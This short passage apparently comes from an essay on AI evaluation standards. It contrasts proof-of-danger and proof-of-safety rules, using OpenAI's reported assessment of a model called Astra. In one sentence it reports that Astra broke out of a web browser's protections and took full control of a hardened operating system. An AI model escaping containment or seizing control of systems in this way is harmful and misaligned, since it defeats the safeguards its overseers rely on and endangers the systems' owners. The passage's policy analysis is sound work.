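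Evaluators also have to decide how much proof they need. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI said that, based on tests and experts' assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI says it later concluded that Astra had reached that level, after the model broke out of a web browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system. In early August, Astra would therefore have been treated as below the threshold under a rule that required proof of danger, but above it under one that required proof of safety.
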